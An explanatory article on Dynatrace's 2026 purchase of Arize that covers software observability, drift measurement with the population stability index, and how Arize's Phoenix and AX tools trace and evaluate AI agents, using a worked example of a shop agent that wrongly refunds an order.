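# Dynatrace's acquisition of the AI observability company Arize

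## What observability software does, and why AI applications strain it

On 13 August 2026, Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize for $915 million in cash and stock (Dynatrace, 2026). Dynatrace, a Boston company, makes software that monitors other companies' applications and servers. Arize, a San Francisco company, makes tools that record and score what AI models and agents do. In *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, Daws (2026) reported the deal's completion on 2 October.

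Both companies sell tools for observability, which means working out what a software system is doing, and why, from the data it emits while running. The word comes from control theory, where a system is observable if its internal state can be determined from its outputs. Software engineers adopted the term because a large web service may consist of dozens of programs on hundreds of machines, too many for anyone to follow by looking inside each one. Programmers add code that makes every program emit records, called telemetry, as it works. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introductory guide from the project that maintains the main open standard for such data, divides telemetry into logs, metrics and traces. Its test of whether an application emits enough is that developers can investigate a fault without first adding more recording code.

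### Logs, metrics and traces

Suppose an online shopper presses "Place order" for a pair of black shoes, and the page hangs for about four seconds before the confirmation appears.

A log is a timestamped message that a program writes when something happens. The shop's order program might write one line when the order comes in and another when it confirms the order. An engineer who reads the two lines learns that the order took four seconds, but very little about where the time went. The other programs involved keep their own logs, full of lines about thousands of other customers, and a log line often doesn't identify the request it belongs to.

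A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the last minute or how busy a processor was. Metrics suit charts and alarms. At the shop, a chart might show that average checkout time has risen from 0.6 seconds to 4 since two o'clock, so the engineer knows that this customer's order was not the only slow one. But the engineer cannot tell from an average which program is responsible.

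For that the engineer needs a trace, the record of one request from start to finish. A trace consists of spans, and each span is one timed step within the request. The first program to receive the order creates an identifier for the whole trace and opens the first span, known as the root. Whenever one program calls another, it passes along the trace's identifier and that of its own span, and the program it calls opens a "child" span that stores both. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span also holds a name, a start time, an end time and a set of attributes, which are labelled facts about the step. For a step that adds an item to a cart, these could be the identifiers of the user, the item and the cart. Monitoring software gathers the spans from all the machines, groups those with the same trace identifier, and rebuilds the order of calls from the parent identifiers. With invented timings,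 the slow order might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Duration | Own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway receives the order (root) | none | 4,200 ms | 50 ms |
| Order program handles it | Gateway | 4,150 ms | 100 ms |
| Payment call | Order program | 250 ms | 250 ms |
| Database query for stock | Order program | 3,800 ms | 3,800 ms |

A span's own time is its duration minus the durations of its children, if the children run one after another, as they do here. The gateway and the order program both have spans of more than four seconds, but they spent nearly all of that time waiting. The database query accounts for 3,800 of the 4,200 milliseconds, or about 90%. The engineer can now check the database and its logs, and may find that someone deleted an index that morning, so every query has to search the whole stock table.

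Companies can produce this telemetry without Dynatrace by using OpenTelemetry, which is free, open-source and independent of any vendor. OpenTelemetry is designed to leave storage and display to other tools. Dynatrace and rivals such as Datadog and New Relic sell those tools, along with alarms and automated analysis. Dynatrace also supplies its own recording code.

### Who uses the tools, and what they pay

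The main users of observability software are site reliability engineers, who keep services available and fast, and platform engineers, who build and maintain the servers, release tools and monitoring that a company's other developers share. Site reliability engineers usually commit to numerical targets for things that matter to a service's users, such as having 99% of pages load within two seconds.

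Vendors charge these teams in different ways. Dynatrace customers commit to a minimum annual spend and draw it down with use. At its list prices of late November 2026, Dynatrace charged $58 a month for full monitoring of a server with 8 GiB of memory. It charged $0.20 to take in each GiB of logs or traces sent separately, plus small fees to store and search them. Any number of employees could log in. Datadog, at its March 2026 prices, billed by the server and by the product. Monitoring a server started at $15 a month, and monitoring the application on it started at $31. Logs cost $0.10 per gigabyte, plus more to make them searchable. New Relic charges by the user, from $10 each on its standard edition, plus $0.40 for every gigabyte of data beyond a free 100 GB a month.

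Under all three schemes, the bill tends to rise with the amount of telemetry. In the company's announcement of the sale, Arize (2026), chief executive Jason Lopatecki predicted that software will have to trace 100 times more data than it does today for AI agents to repair it continuously. He was selling his company to a firm that charges by the gigabyte, so the figure is best read as what both companies hope for.

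Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. In its annual results, Dynatrace (2026) calculates ARR by multiplying the daily revenue from active subscriptions by 365, so a customer who pays $100 a day adds $36,500. Its ARR on 31 March 2026 was $2,054 million. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a rise in ARR growth from 16% to 18% is a rise of 200 basis points.

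Non-GAAP operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding costs such as share-based pay and acquisition charges. GAAP, the standard set of American accounting rules, includes those costs. In the year to March 2026, Dynatrace had revenue of $2,018 million. Its operating profit was $592 million on the non-GAAP measure, a margin of 29%, and $245 million under GAAP, a margin of 12%. Dynatrace names its financial year after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027, and its third quarter began on 1 October 2026.

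### How an AI application fails without an error

Now suppose the shop adds a chat assistant built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. When a customer types a question, the shop's software searches the company's documents for relevant passages, combines them with the question and some standing instructions, and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the model. The model then writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time.

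A customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether she can still return shoes she bought in a sale three weeks ago. The assistant replies politely, in under two seconds, that she has 30 days, but the shop takes back sale goods for only 14 days.

When an AI application gives a false answer, its telemetry can look normal. The trace may have a span for the document search and another for the call to the model, both quick. Error rates and response times are normal, and the log records a completed request. In OpenTelemetry, a span's status is "Error", "Ok", which a developer sets by hand, or "Unset", the default, which means that the operation finished without an error. A model call that finishes without an error gets the same status whether its answer is true or false.

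The wrong answer could have come about in at least two ways. The search may have found the correct returns policy, and the model may have written "30 days" anyway. That would be a hallucination, an output presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the material supplied to the model. Or the search may have found last year's policy, which the model then repeated accurately. The customer sees the same sentence in either case, but an engineer would fix the first fault by changing the prompt or the model, and the second by changing the document search. To tell which fault occurred, the engineer needs a record of the text that went into the model and the text that came out, not just timings and error codes.

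In explaining the purchase, Dynatrace argues that AI systems "fail differently from traditional software", which usually produces an error that engineers can see and reproduce. This somewhat overstates the difference, because ordinary software can also give wrong results while it appears to be running normally. OpenTelemetry's primer gives the example of a shop whose site never goes down, but whose "Add to Cart" button does not always add the black shoes that the customer chose. A programmer can catch that fault with one fixed rule that compares the identifier of the item clicked with that of the item in the cart. No comparable rule exists for a paragraph of advice about returns, because hundreds of different wordings would be correct and a single changed number can make any of them false.

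Language models can also answer the same question well one time and badly the next. At each step a model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software around it commonly picks among them with some randomness. Weston (2026), in *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations*, treats this variability as the main difference from the predictable software for which vendors designed older monitoring tools. It weakens the ordinary pass-or-fail software test, because a single pass is weak evidence that a fault is absent. An assistant that answers a question correctly nine times in ten has a 90% chance of passing one test of that question and a 59% chance of passing five in a row (0.9⁵).

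Developers therefore rely on evaluation, a scored test of an AI system's output that they run before release or on live traffic. Before release, the shop's developers might write 200 questions with acceptable answers, put them to the assistant, and find that it gets 188 right, or 94%. When they change the prompt or switch to a newer model, they run the set again and compare the scores. Live traffic is harder to score because nobody has written an acceptable answer to a question a customer has just typed. The scorer, whether a person or another model, has to apply general criteria, such as whether the reply agrees with the passages that the search returned. According to CRN's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*, Arize's main commercial product serves developers in both settings.

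Aparna Dhinakaran, who founded Arize with Lopatecki, told Weston's outlet that evaluation is now about "actually measuring the quality of the responses", not only about right and wrong. Many failures, including the answer about sale shoes, are simply wrong. Her point applies better to replies that are accurate but incomplete, or correct but useless to the person who asked.

Agents add a further difficulty. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps and calls tools to complete a task. A tool is any other software the model can operate, such as an order database or a payment system. Say the customer tells the shop's agent to return the shoes she bought last week. The agent looks up her orders, finds two pairs, selects the wrong one, issues a refund and emails a postage label. Each tool does what the agent requests and returns a success code, because the mistake is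 in a choice the model made between two calls. In conventional software, an engineer can compare a trace with the sequences of steps the programmer set in advance, but an agent may reasonably take a different route each time. Small error rates also build up over a long task. An agent that chooses correctly 98% of the time at each step, with independent errors, will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

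The older signals still matter, because a bad answer can have an ordinary cause. Dynatrace gives the example of an agent that passes its evaluations before release but fails in production because another service responds slowly, a data source has changed or a tool has stopped working. If the shop's stock service times out, the assistant may guess that the shoes are available. An evaluation would show that the answer was wrong, and the trace would show the timeout, but an engineer needs both together to connect the error to its cause.

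In many companies, the engineers who build the AI application keep its prompts, outputs and evaluation scores in one set of tools, while site reliability and platform engineers monitor the servers and services in another. Most figures on how much trouble this separation causes come from Dynatrace, which has an obvious interest in the results. In its survey of 919 people leading work on AI agents, 51% named technical difficulties in managing and monitoring agents at scale as a top barrier to putting them into production. In a separate Dynatrace report, 67% of site reliability engineers named monitoring AI models as their top use case. Dynatrace cited this result as a reason for buying Arize.

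## Arize from 2020 to 2025: from monitoring prediction models to monitoring agents

Jason Lopatecki and Aparna Dhinakaran founded Arize in 2020 to monitor prediction models. These models do a much narrower job than the chat assistants and agents that Arize's customers run today. A prediction model takes in a fixed set of facts, called features, and returns a number or a category. A bank's fraud model might take the amount, place and time of a card payment and return a 3% probability of fraud. Other prediction models forecast demand for a product or estimate the chance that someone will click on an advertisement.

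Lopatecki co-founded TubeMogul, a video-advertising company that Adobe bought in 2016, and then ran a machine-learning team at Adobe. Foundation Capital's *Making AI work in the real world*, written by the investor who backed both of his companies, describes a problem he kept running into there. A model would start making worse decisions while every system around it reported no problems, and neither the data scientist who built it nor the engineer on call could explain why. Dhinakaran met Lopatecki while she was an intern at TubeMogul. She later spent three years at Uber, where she led development of its first system for managing models throughout their life cycle.

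An investor has an incentive to make a company's founding story appealing, but other accounts from the time describe the same gap. According to *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020), companies traditionally checked models in use by having people periodically review the logs, which was slow and expensive.

Foundation Capital signed its term sheet with Arize in February 2020, when the company had no product and no revenue. Foundation Capital's announcement of the investment, *Introducing Arize*, described the company as "New Relic or Datadog for ML" (machine learning). Arize's eventual product stored a model's inputs and predictions from live use alongside its training and testing data so engineers could compare them. The product also alerted engineers when something changed and broke results down by group, because a credit model can be right 90% of the time overall and still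 do terribly on people who have recently defaulted. By September 2021, according to the company announcement in AIwire's *Arize AI Raises $19 Million Series A Financing for Machine Learning Observability* (2021), customers included Twilio and Adobe, where models decided which advertising spots to buy. Other customers used Arize to monitor fraud detection, pricing and demand forecasting models.

The pandemic helped Arize's sales. A demand model fitted to 2019 shopping was a poor guide to April 2020, though Foundation Capital's *Build AI Better* exaggerates when it says the pandemic made every machine-learning model in use obsolete "in an instant".

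### Why the true outcome arrives late

Engineers can check a prediction model by comparing its predictions with what happened, which they call the ground truth. This works well for a model that predicts clicks, because the person either clicks within moments or doesn't, and for a delivery estimate, which can be checked when the order arrives. In Arize's *The Playbook to Monitor Your Model's Performance in Production*, Dhinakaran calls such cases the exception.

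A bank usually learns of a fraud only when the cardholder notices it. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working fraud detection system. The bank had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. If a fraud model starts missing a new type of fraud on Monday morning, on Tuesday the bank will know about fewer than a third of the affected cards, and it can't yet tell whether there was little fraud or the reports are late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this interval the "blind period", and reports that confirming a suspected problem takes six months or longer in some cases.

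With loans, some outcomes never arrive. If a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those 600 default, the lender knows that 5% of the people it approved failed to repay, but not how many of the other 400 would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from simple lateness. A delay unrelated to the model or the outcome only makes the measured accuracy out of date, but if the model's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, the measured accuracy is biased, and waiting longer will not correct it.

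For the loan case, Dhinakaran proposes a hold-out group, for which the lender ignores the model's predictions and sees what happens. This gives unbiased evidence, but the lender makes some bad loans. A cheaper option is to track a proxy, an early sign that tends to correlate with the outcome, such as the share of borrowers who have made a late payment.

### Drift and the population stability index

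A model's inputs and outputs, unlike the outcomes, are available immediately. Arize therefore offered another proxy, drift, which is a change in these inputs or outputs compared with a reference period. A large change is a warning because a model fitted to one kind of data may do badly on another.

Arize's *Using Statistical Distances for Machine Learning Observability* (2021) describes two kinds of reference data for measuring drift. A fixed reference, such as the training data, shows how far the data has moved since the model was built. A moving reference, such as last week's data, reveals sudden breaks but can miss a slow change because the reference moves too. Many of the causes of drift that Arize lists are ordinary software faults, such as a date changing format, an outside supplier dropping a field, or a daily file failing to arrive. Drift monitoring is most convincing for these faults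 because an engineer who sees the alarm can find and fix them without waiting to learn whether the model's predictions were right.

To put a number on drift, Arize's platform used the population stability index (PSI) as one of its main default measures. Lenders had long used it to check whether this year's applicants resembled the ones on whom they had built a credit score. The engineer divides a feature's values into bins and works out what share of cases falls into each bin, first in the reference period and then in the current one. With e as the reference share and a as the current share, the index is

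PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where the sum runs over all the bins and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a fraud model's training data had half its payments under $20, 30% between $20 and $100, and 20% above $100, and that this week's shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Payment size | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| $20 to $100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
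| Over $100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.241** |

When a bin's share falls, the difference and the logarithm are both negative, so their product is positive. Shrinking and growing bins therefore both add to the total. Swapping the two periods does not change the index, because it is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. This divergence, a standard measure from information theory, is 0.124 in one direction here and 0.117 in the other.

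The logarithm gives extra weight to changes in small bins. In an example from Arize, the share of loan applicants who want the money for medical bills rises from 2% to 8%, while the share who want it for a vacation falls from 23% to 17%. Both shares change by six percentage points, but the first change adds 0.083 to the index and the second only 0.018. If a bin was empty in the reference period, the formula fails because it requires dividing by zero. Arize considers handling empty bins more important in practice than finding the ideal number of bins.

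By the rule of thumb in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value between 0.1 and 0.25 means a small change and a higher value means a substantial one. The payments example, at 0.24, falls just short of substantial even though the share of payments over $100 has doubled. It would still set off an alarm set at 0.2. The formula doesn't tie either threshold to a loss of accuracy, and Arize advises customers to base the threshold on the feature's own recent history.

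A fixed threshold also ignores sample size. The review cites work by Yurdakul and Naranjo showing that, with enough data, a rescaled version of the index follows a chi-square distribution when the underlying data has not changed. With ten bins and a very large reference sample, chance alone therefore produces an average index of about 9/n for n current cases, or 0.09 for 100 payments and 0.18 for 50. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods and found frequent false alarms below about 200 samples.

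Having more features makes this worse. If a model has 100 features and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, the engineers can expect one false alarm a day. In the same simulations, a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests rises, cut false alarms substantially but often made the tests miss real changes.

### What drift cannot show

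Even a real change may do no harm. Arize's 2021 guide gives the example of a company that launches its model in a new market, where the inputs and predictions may both shift even though the model works well. A feature can also change a lot without mattering much if the model gives it almost no weight.

The opposite error, in which the index misses a real failure, is more dangerous. Datadog explains that in concept drift, the relationship between a model's input and output changes, so what the model learned in training no longer holds. Suppose thieves stop buying televisions with stolen cards and start buying $40 of groceries. The mix of payment sizes barely changes and the index stays near zero, but the model now classifies the fraudulent payments as safe. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that fraudsters do adapt in this way, keeping their payments statistically similar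 to legitimate ones.

The index can also miss changes in the inputs, because engineers normally apply it to one feature at a time. For example, half of a shop's orders might come from new customers and half might arrive at night, with no link between the two. A month later, both shares are still half, but every night order comes from a new customer. The index is zero for each feature, even though night orders from new customers have grown from a quarter of all orders to half.

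A better statistic can fix the last problem but not concept drift. Two situations with the same inputs and predictions but different outcomes produce identical drift data, so no calculation on that data can tell them apart. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) says that measuring a model's decline without outcomes is impossible in general. Some progress is possible in avoiding false alarms from harmless shifts. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) proposed an alarm based on disagreement between predictive models. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data, and reported few false alarms when a shift did not hurt performance.

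Arize's advice on drift is inconsistent. The 2021 guide warns engineers not to investigate a change "just because something changed", and tells them to check it against measures of performance. But Arize's *Best Practices for Monitors* calls drift in predictions "an excellent way to monitor performance without ground truth values". The 2021 guide's advice is better. Drift is a good reason to examine a model, but the examination still requires some true outcomes, even if the company has to pay people to label a sample by hand.

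### Embeddings for text and images

The stability index only works on data that can be sorted into bins. Arize puts the practical limit for a categorical feature at around 50 to 100 different values, and text exceeds that because almost every message that customers type is unique.

In June 2022 Arize released monitoring for text and images, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a neural network produces for a piece of text or an image. Items with similar content get similar lists. For example, "Where is my parcel?" and "My order hasn't come" share only the word "my", but their embeddings should be similar.

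One simple way to measure drift is to average the embeddings from the reference period, average the current ones, and take the distance between the two averages. If each embedding had only two numbers and the average moved from (0.2, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.3), the distance would be √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. That number doesn't show what changed, so an engineer has to read the messages that caused the shift and may discover, say, that customers have started writing in Portuguese. Averages can also hide a change if some embeddings shift one way and others shift the opposite way.

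In *Arize AI's Next Era of Growth* (September 2022), Lopatecki argued that companies needed this because text and image models are notoriously hard to troubleshoot and hand-labelling is costly. Both points are fair, but the method shares the stability index's main weakness, because a model may answer unfamiliar messages well and familiar ones badly.

### Phoenix and the turn to language models

That weakness mattered more after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Arize's early customers had trained their own models. According to Foundation Capital, companies then began to build on language models rented from others, and software engineers chose the monitoring tool more often than data scientists did. Unlike with card payments, there was often no later outcome to show whether a chat assistant's answer was right.

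Arize released Phoenix, a free open-source tool for examining language models, on 26 April 2023. The first version drew heavily on the company's earlier work. According to Arize (2023), it ran inside a notebook, an interactive document in which data scientists write and run code, and used embeddings to find clusters of similar inputs that had received misleading or false answers. It also measured embedding drift. In May, the free edition of Arize's main product gained similar monitoring of prompts and responses, according to APMdigest's *Arize AI Launches LLM Observability Tool*.

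That October, Arize (2023) made a bigger break with the old method by announcing that Phoenix could record traces and spans for applications built on language models. The same release added ready-made evaluations by a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. These evaluations checked for hallucination and whether a document search had returned relevant passages, among other things. Traces and scores let a developer examine the single answer a customer complained about, whereas drift compares one large group of cases with another. Developers could also run Phoenix on their own machines without sending data to a vendor, which appealed to teams still experimenting.

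It is harder to say how widely people used Phoenix. In February 2025, Arize (2025) reported more than two million downloads a month, but this doesn't show how many people used the tool, because an automated system that reinstalls it for each test of a program can download it many times a day. The customer figures are equally imprecise. In September 2022, Arize (2022) said that customers used its platform to track "hundreds of billions of predictions per month", but a few very large users such as Uber could have accounted for most of that volume. In March 2024, the introduction to Cerebral Valley's interview with Dhinakaran, *Arize is expanding the field of AI observability* (2024), mentioned "thousands of developers and enterprises" without separating paying customers from other users. According to NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* (2026), the company had disclosed neither its exact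 number of paying customers nor its annual recurring revenue by the time of the sale.

By early 2025 Arize was presenting itself mainly as a tool for people who build agents. In a post on that February's funding round, its founders predicted that agents would make decisions in trading, logistics and critical infrastructure, often without direct human oversight. Its commercial product, Arize AX, covered agents and language models but still monitored the older prediction models. In 2024 Arize had launched Copilot, an assistant that helped engineers debug agent traces and write evaluations. In March 2025 it bought Velvet, a startup that made an AI gateway, which is software that sits between an application and the models it calls.

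Arize's first customers wanted to monitor models for fraud, advertising and demand. Lopatecki described the company's origins differently when he sold it in 2026. TechTarget's *Dynatrace acquires Arize for AI agent development* quotes him as writing that "Arize was built as an agent-first platform". In Dynatrace's announcement, he said that he and Dhinakaran had founded it because AI teams needed to know that "their agents were actually working correctly, not just running". The two periods are connected by the trouble he had at Adobe, where a model got worse while every other system looked healthy.

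### The funding rounds and Datadog's stake

Arize raised about $131 million in four rounds.

| Round | Date | Sum | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | February 2020 | $4.02 million | Foundation Capital |
| Series A | September 2021 | $19 million | Battery Ventures |
| Series B | September 2022 | $38 million | TCV |
| Series C | February 2025 | $70 million | Adams Street Partners |

The seed figure is the least certain because it comes from a startup database entry, Seedtable's *Arize AI, Inc*, though it fits the total of $61 million that Arc's *Arize AI* gives for September 2022. The Series C raised more than the first three rounds combined. It came 29 months after the previous round, and in that time the company had rebuilt its product for language models. Its staff also grew. SiliconANGLE's *AI observability startup Arize AI secures $38M in funding* (2022) reported a plan to reach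 about 100 employees by the end of that year, and TechTarget put the number at 200 in 2026.

The new investors in the Series C included Datadog, Microsoft's venture fund M12, and PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages. Datadog is one of Dynatrace's main rivals and sells its own tools for monitoring language models. It held shares in Arize when Dynatrace agreed to buy the company.

NAND Research argues that the stake gave Datadog a view of Arize's technology and plans, which would end when the sale closed. This is plausible, but NAND cites no terms of the investment, and a small shareholder may see little more than financial reports. The size of the stake is also unclear, because Arize's announcement did not break down the $70 million by investor. If Datadog kept its shares until the sale, some of Dynatrace's money will have gone to a competitor. Datadog would have received cash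 and no stake in the combined business, since Dynatrace reserved the equity part of the price for Arize's employees.

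## How Arize records and scores what an AI agent does

In 2026 Arize offered two products that record and score what an AI agent does: Phoenix, which is free and which companies run on their own machines, and Arize AX, a paid platform that Arize manages. Developers can use either one to store traces, attach scores to them, and test a change to an agent against saved examples.

### Phoenix and Arize AX

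A developer can install and start Phoenix on a laptop with two commands. Larger teams can spread it over several servers, according to Langfuse (2026), which sells a competing product. In its notes to version 22.0.1, dated 21 November 2026, Arize (2026) lists tracing, evaluations, versioned datasets and prompts, and a "playground" where developers replay a recorded model call with a different prompt or model. Phoenix also has a built-in assistant, PXI, for debugging traces. Arize released versions 13 to 22 between February and November 2026, and by the usual numbering convention each major version can break existing installations. A company that runs Phoenix itself therefore takes on regular upgrade work.

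Arize calls Phoenix open-source, but its licence, the Elastic License 2.0, restricts how people can use it. The most widely accepted definition of open source, from the Open Source Initiative, does not allow restrictions on the kind of use. Anyone can read Phoenix's code and use, copy, modify and redistribute it free of charge, including for business, so a bank can adapt it for its own developers. The licence forbids offering Phoenix to others as a hosted or managed service that gives them a substantial part of its features, so a cloud company cannot sell "managed Phoenix" in competition with Arize AX. Users also may not bypass licence-key protection or remove copyright notices.

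Arize AX customers pay Arize to run the scoring as well as store the traces. According to Arize's *Online LLM-as-a-Judge*, the platform starts an evaluation when traces arrive, calls the judging model, retries failed calls and writes the result back onto the trace. A developer can ask AX's assistant, Alyx, for a test of whether replies keep a formal tone, and Alyx will write the judge's prompt, choose the possible labels and work out which trace fields the judge needs to read.

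### One refund, span by span

Suppose the customer who bought shoes in a sale three weeks ago tells the shop's agent, "Please refund order 1847." The agent refunds her $49, although she has missed the 14-day limit for sale goods.

The table shows what a trace of this refund might contain. The steps come from Arize's developer guide, *AI agent tracing and evaluation*, but the contents and figures are made up. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes, and the costs are based on a price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

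| Span | Kind | Main contents | Time | Tokens in / out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| support_agent (root) | AGENT | Customer's message, final reply | 5.8 s | 3,600 / 190 (total) | 1.37¢ (total) |
| classify_request | LLM | Prompt, output "refund" | 0.6 s | 400 / 10 | 0.14¢ |
| look_up_order | TOOL | Order 1847: sale shoes, $49, 21 days ago | 0.2 s | | |
| retrieve_refund_policy | RETRIEVER | Search query, returns policy version 3 | 0.3 s | | |
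| decide_refund_eligibility | LLM | Prompt with order and policy, output "eligible" | 2.1 s | 2,000 / 100 | 0.75¢ |
| issue_refund | TOOL | Order 1847, $49.00, status OK | 0.9 s | | |
| compose_response | LLM | Prompt, output "I've refunded your $49" | 1.6 s | 1,200 / 80 | 0.48¢ |

Spans for model calls hold the most information. According to Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds*, they have fields for the full chat history sent to the model, its response, its name and settings, the tools available to it, the token counts, the cost, and the reason it stopped generating. A tool span has the tool's name and the parameters it received.

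To find out why the agent approved the refund, a developer opens the eligibility span and reads the prompt. The prompt contains version 3 of the returns policy, which allowed 30 days to return any item. The shop has since replaced it with version 4, which cut the period for sale goods to 14 days. The model correctly applied the text it received, so the fault lies in the document search.

The policy search and the eligibility decision are both children of the same agent span, so their positions and times show only that the search came first. Arize's guide slightly overstates this when it says the hierarchy of spans shows that the search "informed the eligibility decision". The stored prompt is better evidence because it shows that the policy text reached the model, but a developer still has to infer that the model relied on it. The developer can test this by replaying the call with version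 4 in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

The trace also has no span for verifying the customer's identity, a gap that is easier to miss than a visible error. Arize advises developers to begin by listing the steps a healthy run should contain, and its list for a refund starts with this check. The agent may have skipped it, or the developers may never have added code to record it.

Gaps of the latter kind are common because of how the recording works. Arize's libraries automatically record calls to popular models and frameworks. When an application calls a model directly, the library can record the model's request to issue a refund. But the refund function runs in the shop's own program, which the library does not record, so a developer has to add a span around that function by hand. Even a successful tool span is weaker evidence than the shop's payment records, and Arize recommends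 checking those records rather than trusting the agent's claim that it issued the refund.

### OpenInference and OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry supplies the parts of this trace that ordinary software also needs, including the identifiers, the parent links and the protocol for sending spans. Developers still have to agree on names for the parts specific to AI. If one team stores prompt text under `prompt` and another under `input.text`, any tool that reads both needs a translation table.

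OpenInference is Arize's set of agreed names, published with the recording libraries. For example, the prompt in a model call goes under `llm.input_messages`. In August 2026 OpenInference had eleven kinds of span, including the four in the refund trace. By November Arize had added a twelfth, for models that choose among fixed answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to a directory entry for *OpenInference*. Unlike Phoenix's licence, Apache 2.0 lets a competitor build a commercial hosted service on the code.

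OpenTelemetry has conventions of its own for generative AI, with names that start with `gen_ai`. The two sets describe much the same things:

| Step in the refund | OpenTelemetry operation | OpenInference span kind |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agent run | `invoke_agent` | AGENT |
| Model call | `chat` | LLM |
| Policy search | `retrieval` | RETRIEVER |
| Order lookup, refund | `execute_tool` | TOOL |

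Arize argues in *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* that its names are more stable than OpenTelemetry's and that its libraries cover more frameworks. Arize has an interest in saying so, but the point about stability is fair. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had the status "Development" in April 2026, and the May release included a breaking change to how developers name tool spans.

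Customers can use OpenInference names, OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai` names, or both. When a span with `gen_ai` names reaches Arize AX, AX adds the matching OpenInference names and keeps the originals. If a span already has both and they disagree, AX uses the OpenInference value. If AX does not recognise the type of operation, it leaves the span kind blank. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), OpenTelemetry's data-collection program gained a component in May that converts OpenInference names into OpenTelemetry's.

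That month Datadog also reported that Arize had offered to donate its recording libraries, which developers download millions of times a month, to the OpenTelemetry project. The offer left out the OpenInference names, and OpenTelemetry's own vocabulary would remain the standard there. If every vendor can read the same spans, a customer can switch to or from Arize by changing little more than where the application sends its data. This looks like a sensible trade for Arize, because customers who switch to it will probably build evaluations and test sets inside AX that are harder to move than the traces.

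### Code checks, human labels and model judges

A developer can score the refund with code, a person or a model judge. Code is best when the developer can state the rule exactly. A short program can test whether the identity check came before the refund, whether the refund ran no more than once, and whether the amount did not exceed the order's price. The refund of order 1847 fails the first test. Such tests cost almost nothing to run and give the same answer every time.

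Human reviewers are slow and expensive, but developers need their labels to check the automatic scores against. Arize advises having reviewers label each example without seeing the automatic score, and recording where they disagree. If two experienced employees of the shop disagree about whether a refund was right, the returns policy may be unclear, and a better automatic judge won't fix the policy.

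A model judge suits questions that need some understanding of language, such as whether the refund decision follows from the order and the policy. The developer writes a prompt that states one criterion, the evidence to consider and the conditions for a pass. The prompt has blanks for the customer's message, the policy and the decision, which AX fills from the spans before sending it to the judging model. The model returns a label, a score and a short explanation. AX stores these on the span, so a developer can search for every refund labeled "fail".

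Arize recommends giving each judge a single criterion, because an overall quality score can hide the fact that a polite, fast agent often picks the wrong tool. It also recommends letting judges answer "insufficient evidence".

A judge can only check a decision against the evidence it receives. If the developer fills the blank for the policy with the document the agent retrieved, the judge will compare the decision with version 3 and pass the refund. That judge can catch a model that ignores its documents, but it can't tell when the search returned an old one. To catch that, the developer needs a separate check, such as a line of code that compares the retrieved policy's version number with the current one.

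Evaluations can cover a single span, a whole trace or a session, which is a group of related traces that usually make up one conversation. An evaluator can judge whether the retrieved policy was relevant from one span. It needs the whole trace to judge whether the agent verified the customer's identity before paying her, or looked up the same order five times. If the customer had to explain her problem in three successive messages, the fault may show up only in the session.

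An agent may have several good ways to do a task, such as searching for flights before hotels or after. Arize therefore suggests writing rules about which steps must occur, which must not, and which must come before others, and requiring an exact sequence only when the company's policy does. It also suggests scoring the result separately from the steps taken. Suppose the customer had been entitled to her refund, but the agent had still skipped the identity check. A test of the final reply would pass, although the same agent would have paid an impostor. Arize calls a correct result reached this way a "lucky or unsafe success".

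A judge may also receive only part of a long run. According to Arize's *Trace and session evals*, AX cuts off each value it passes to a judge at 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens of English, though some judging models have a higher limit. For a session, it gathers spans from no more than 24 hours before the period it is scoring. If a customer complains on Monday and returns on Thursday, the judge may receive only Thursday's part of the conversation.

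### Testing before release and sampling live traffic

Before release, developers run the agent on a fixed dataset, in which each entry can list required actions, forbidden actions and an expected answer. The entry for order 1847 could require looking up the order and verifying the customer's identity, forbid issuing a refund, and include an expected answer that explains the 14-day limit. Developers can compare two versions of the agent on the same entries, which Arize calls an experiment.

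The team then needs a rule for deciding whether to release the change. Arize suggests different thresholds for different tests. A team might want at least 90% of replies to pass a helpfulness test but 100% to pass a permissions check. Arize also warns against relying on averages. In its example, a change raises overall task success by 3.2% but lowers success on refunds by 8.4%.

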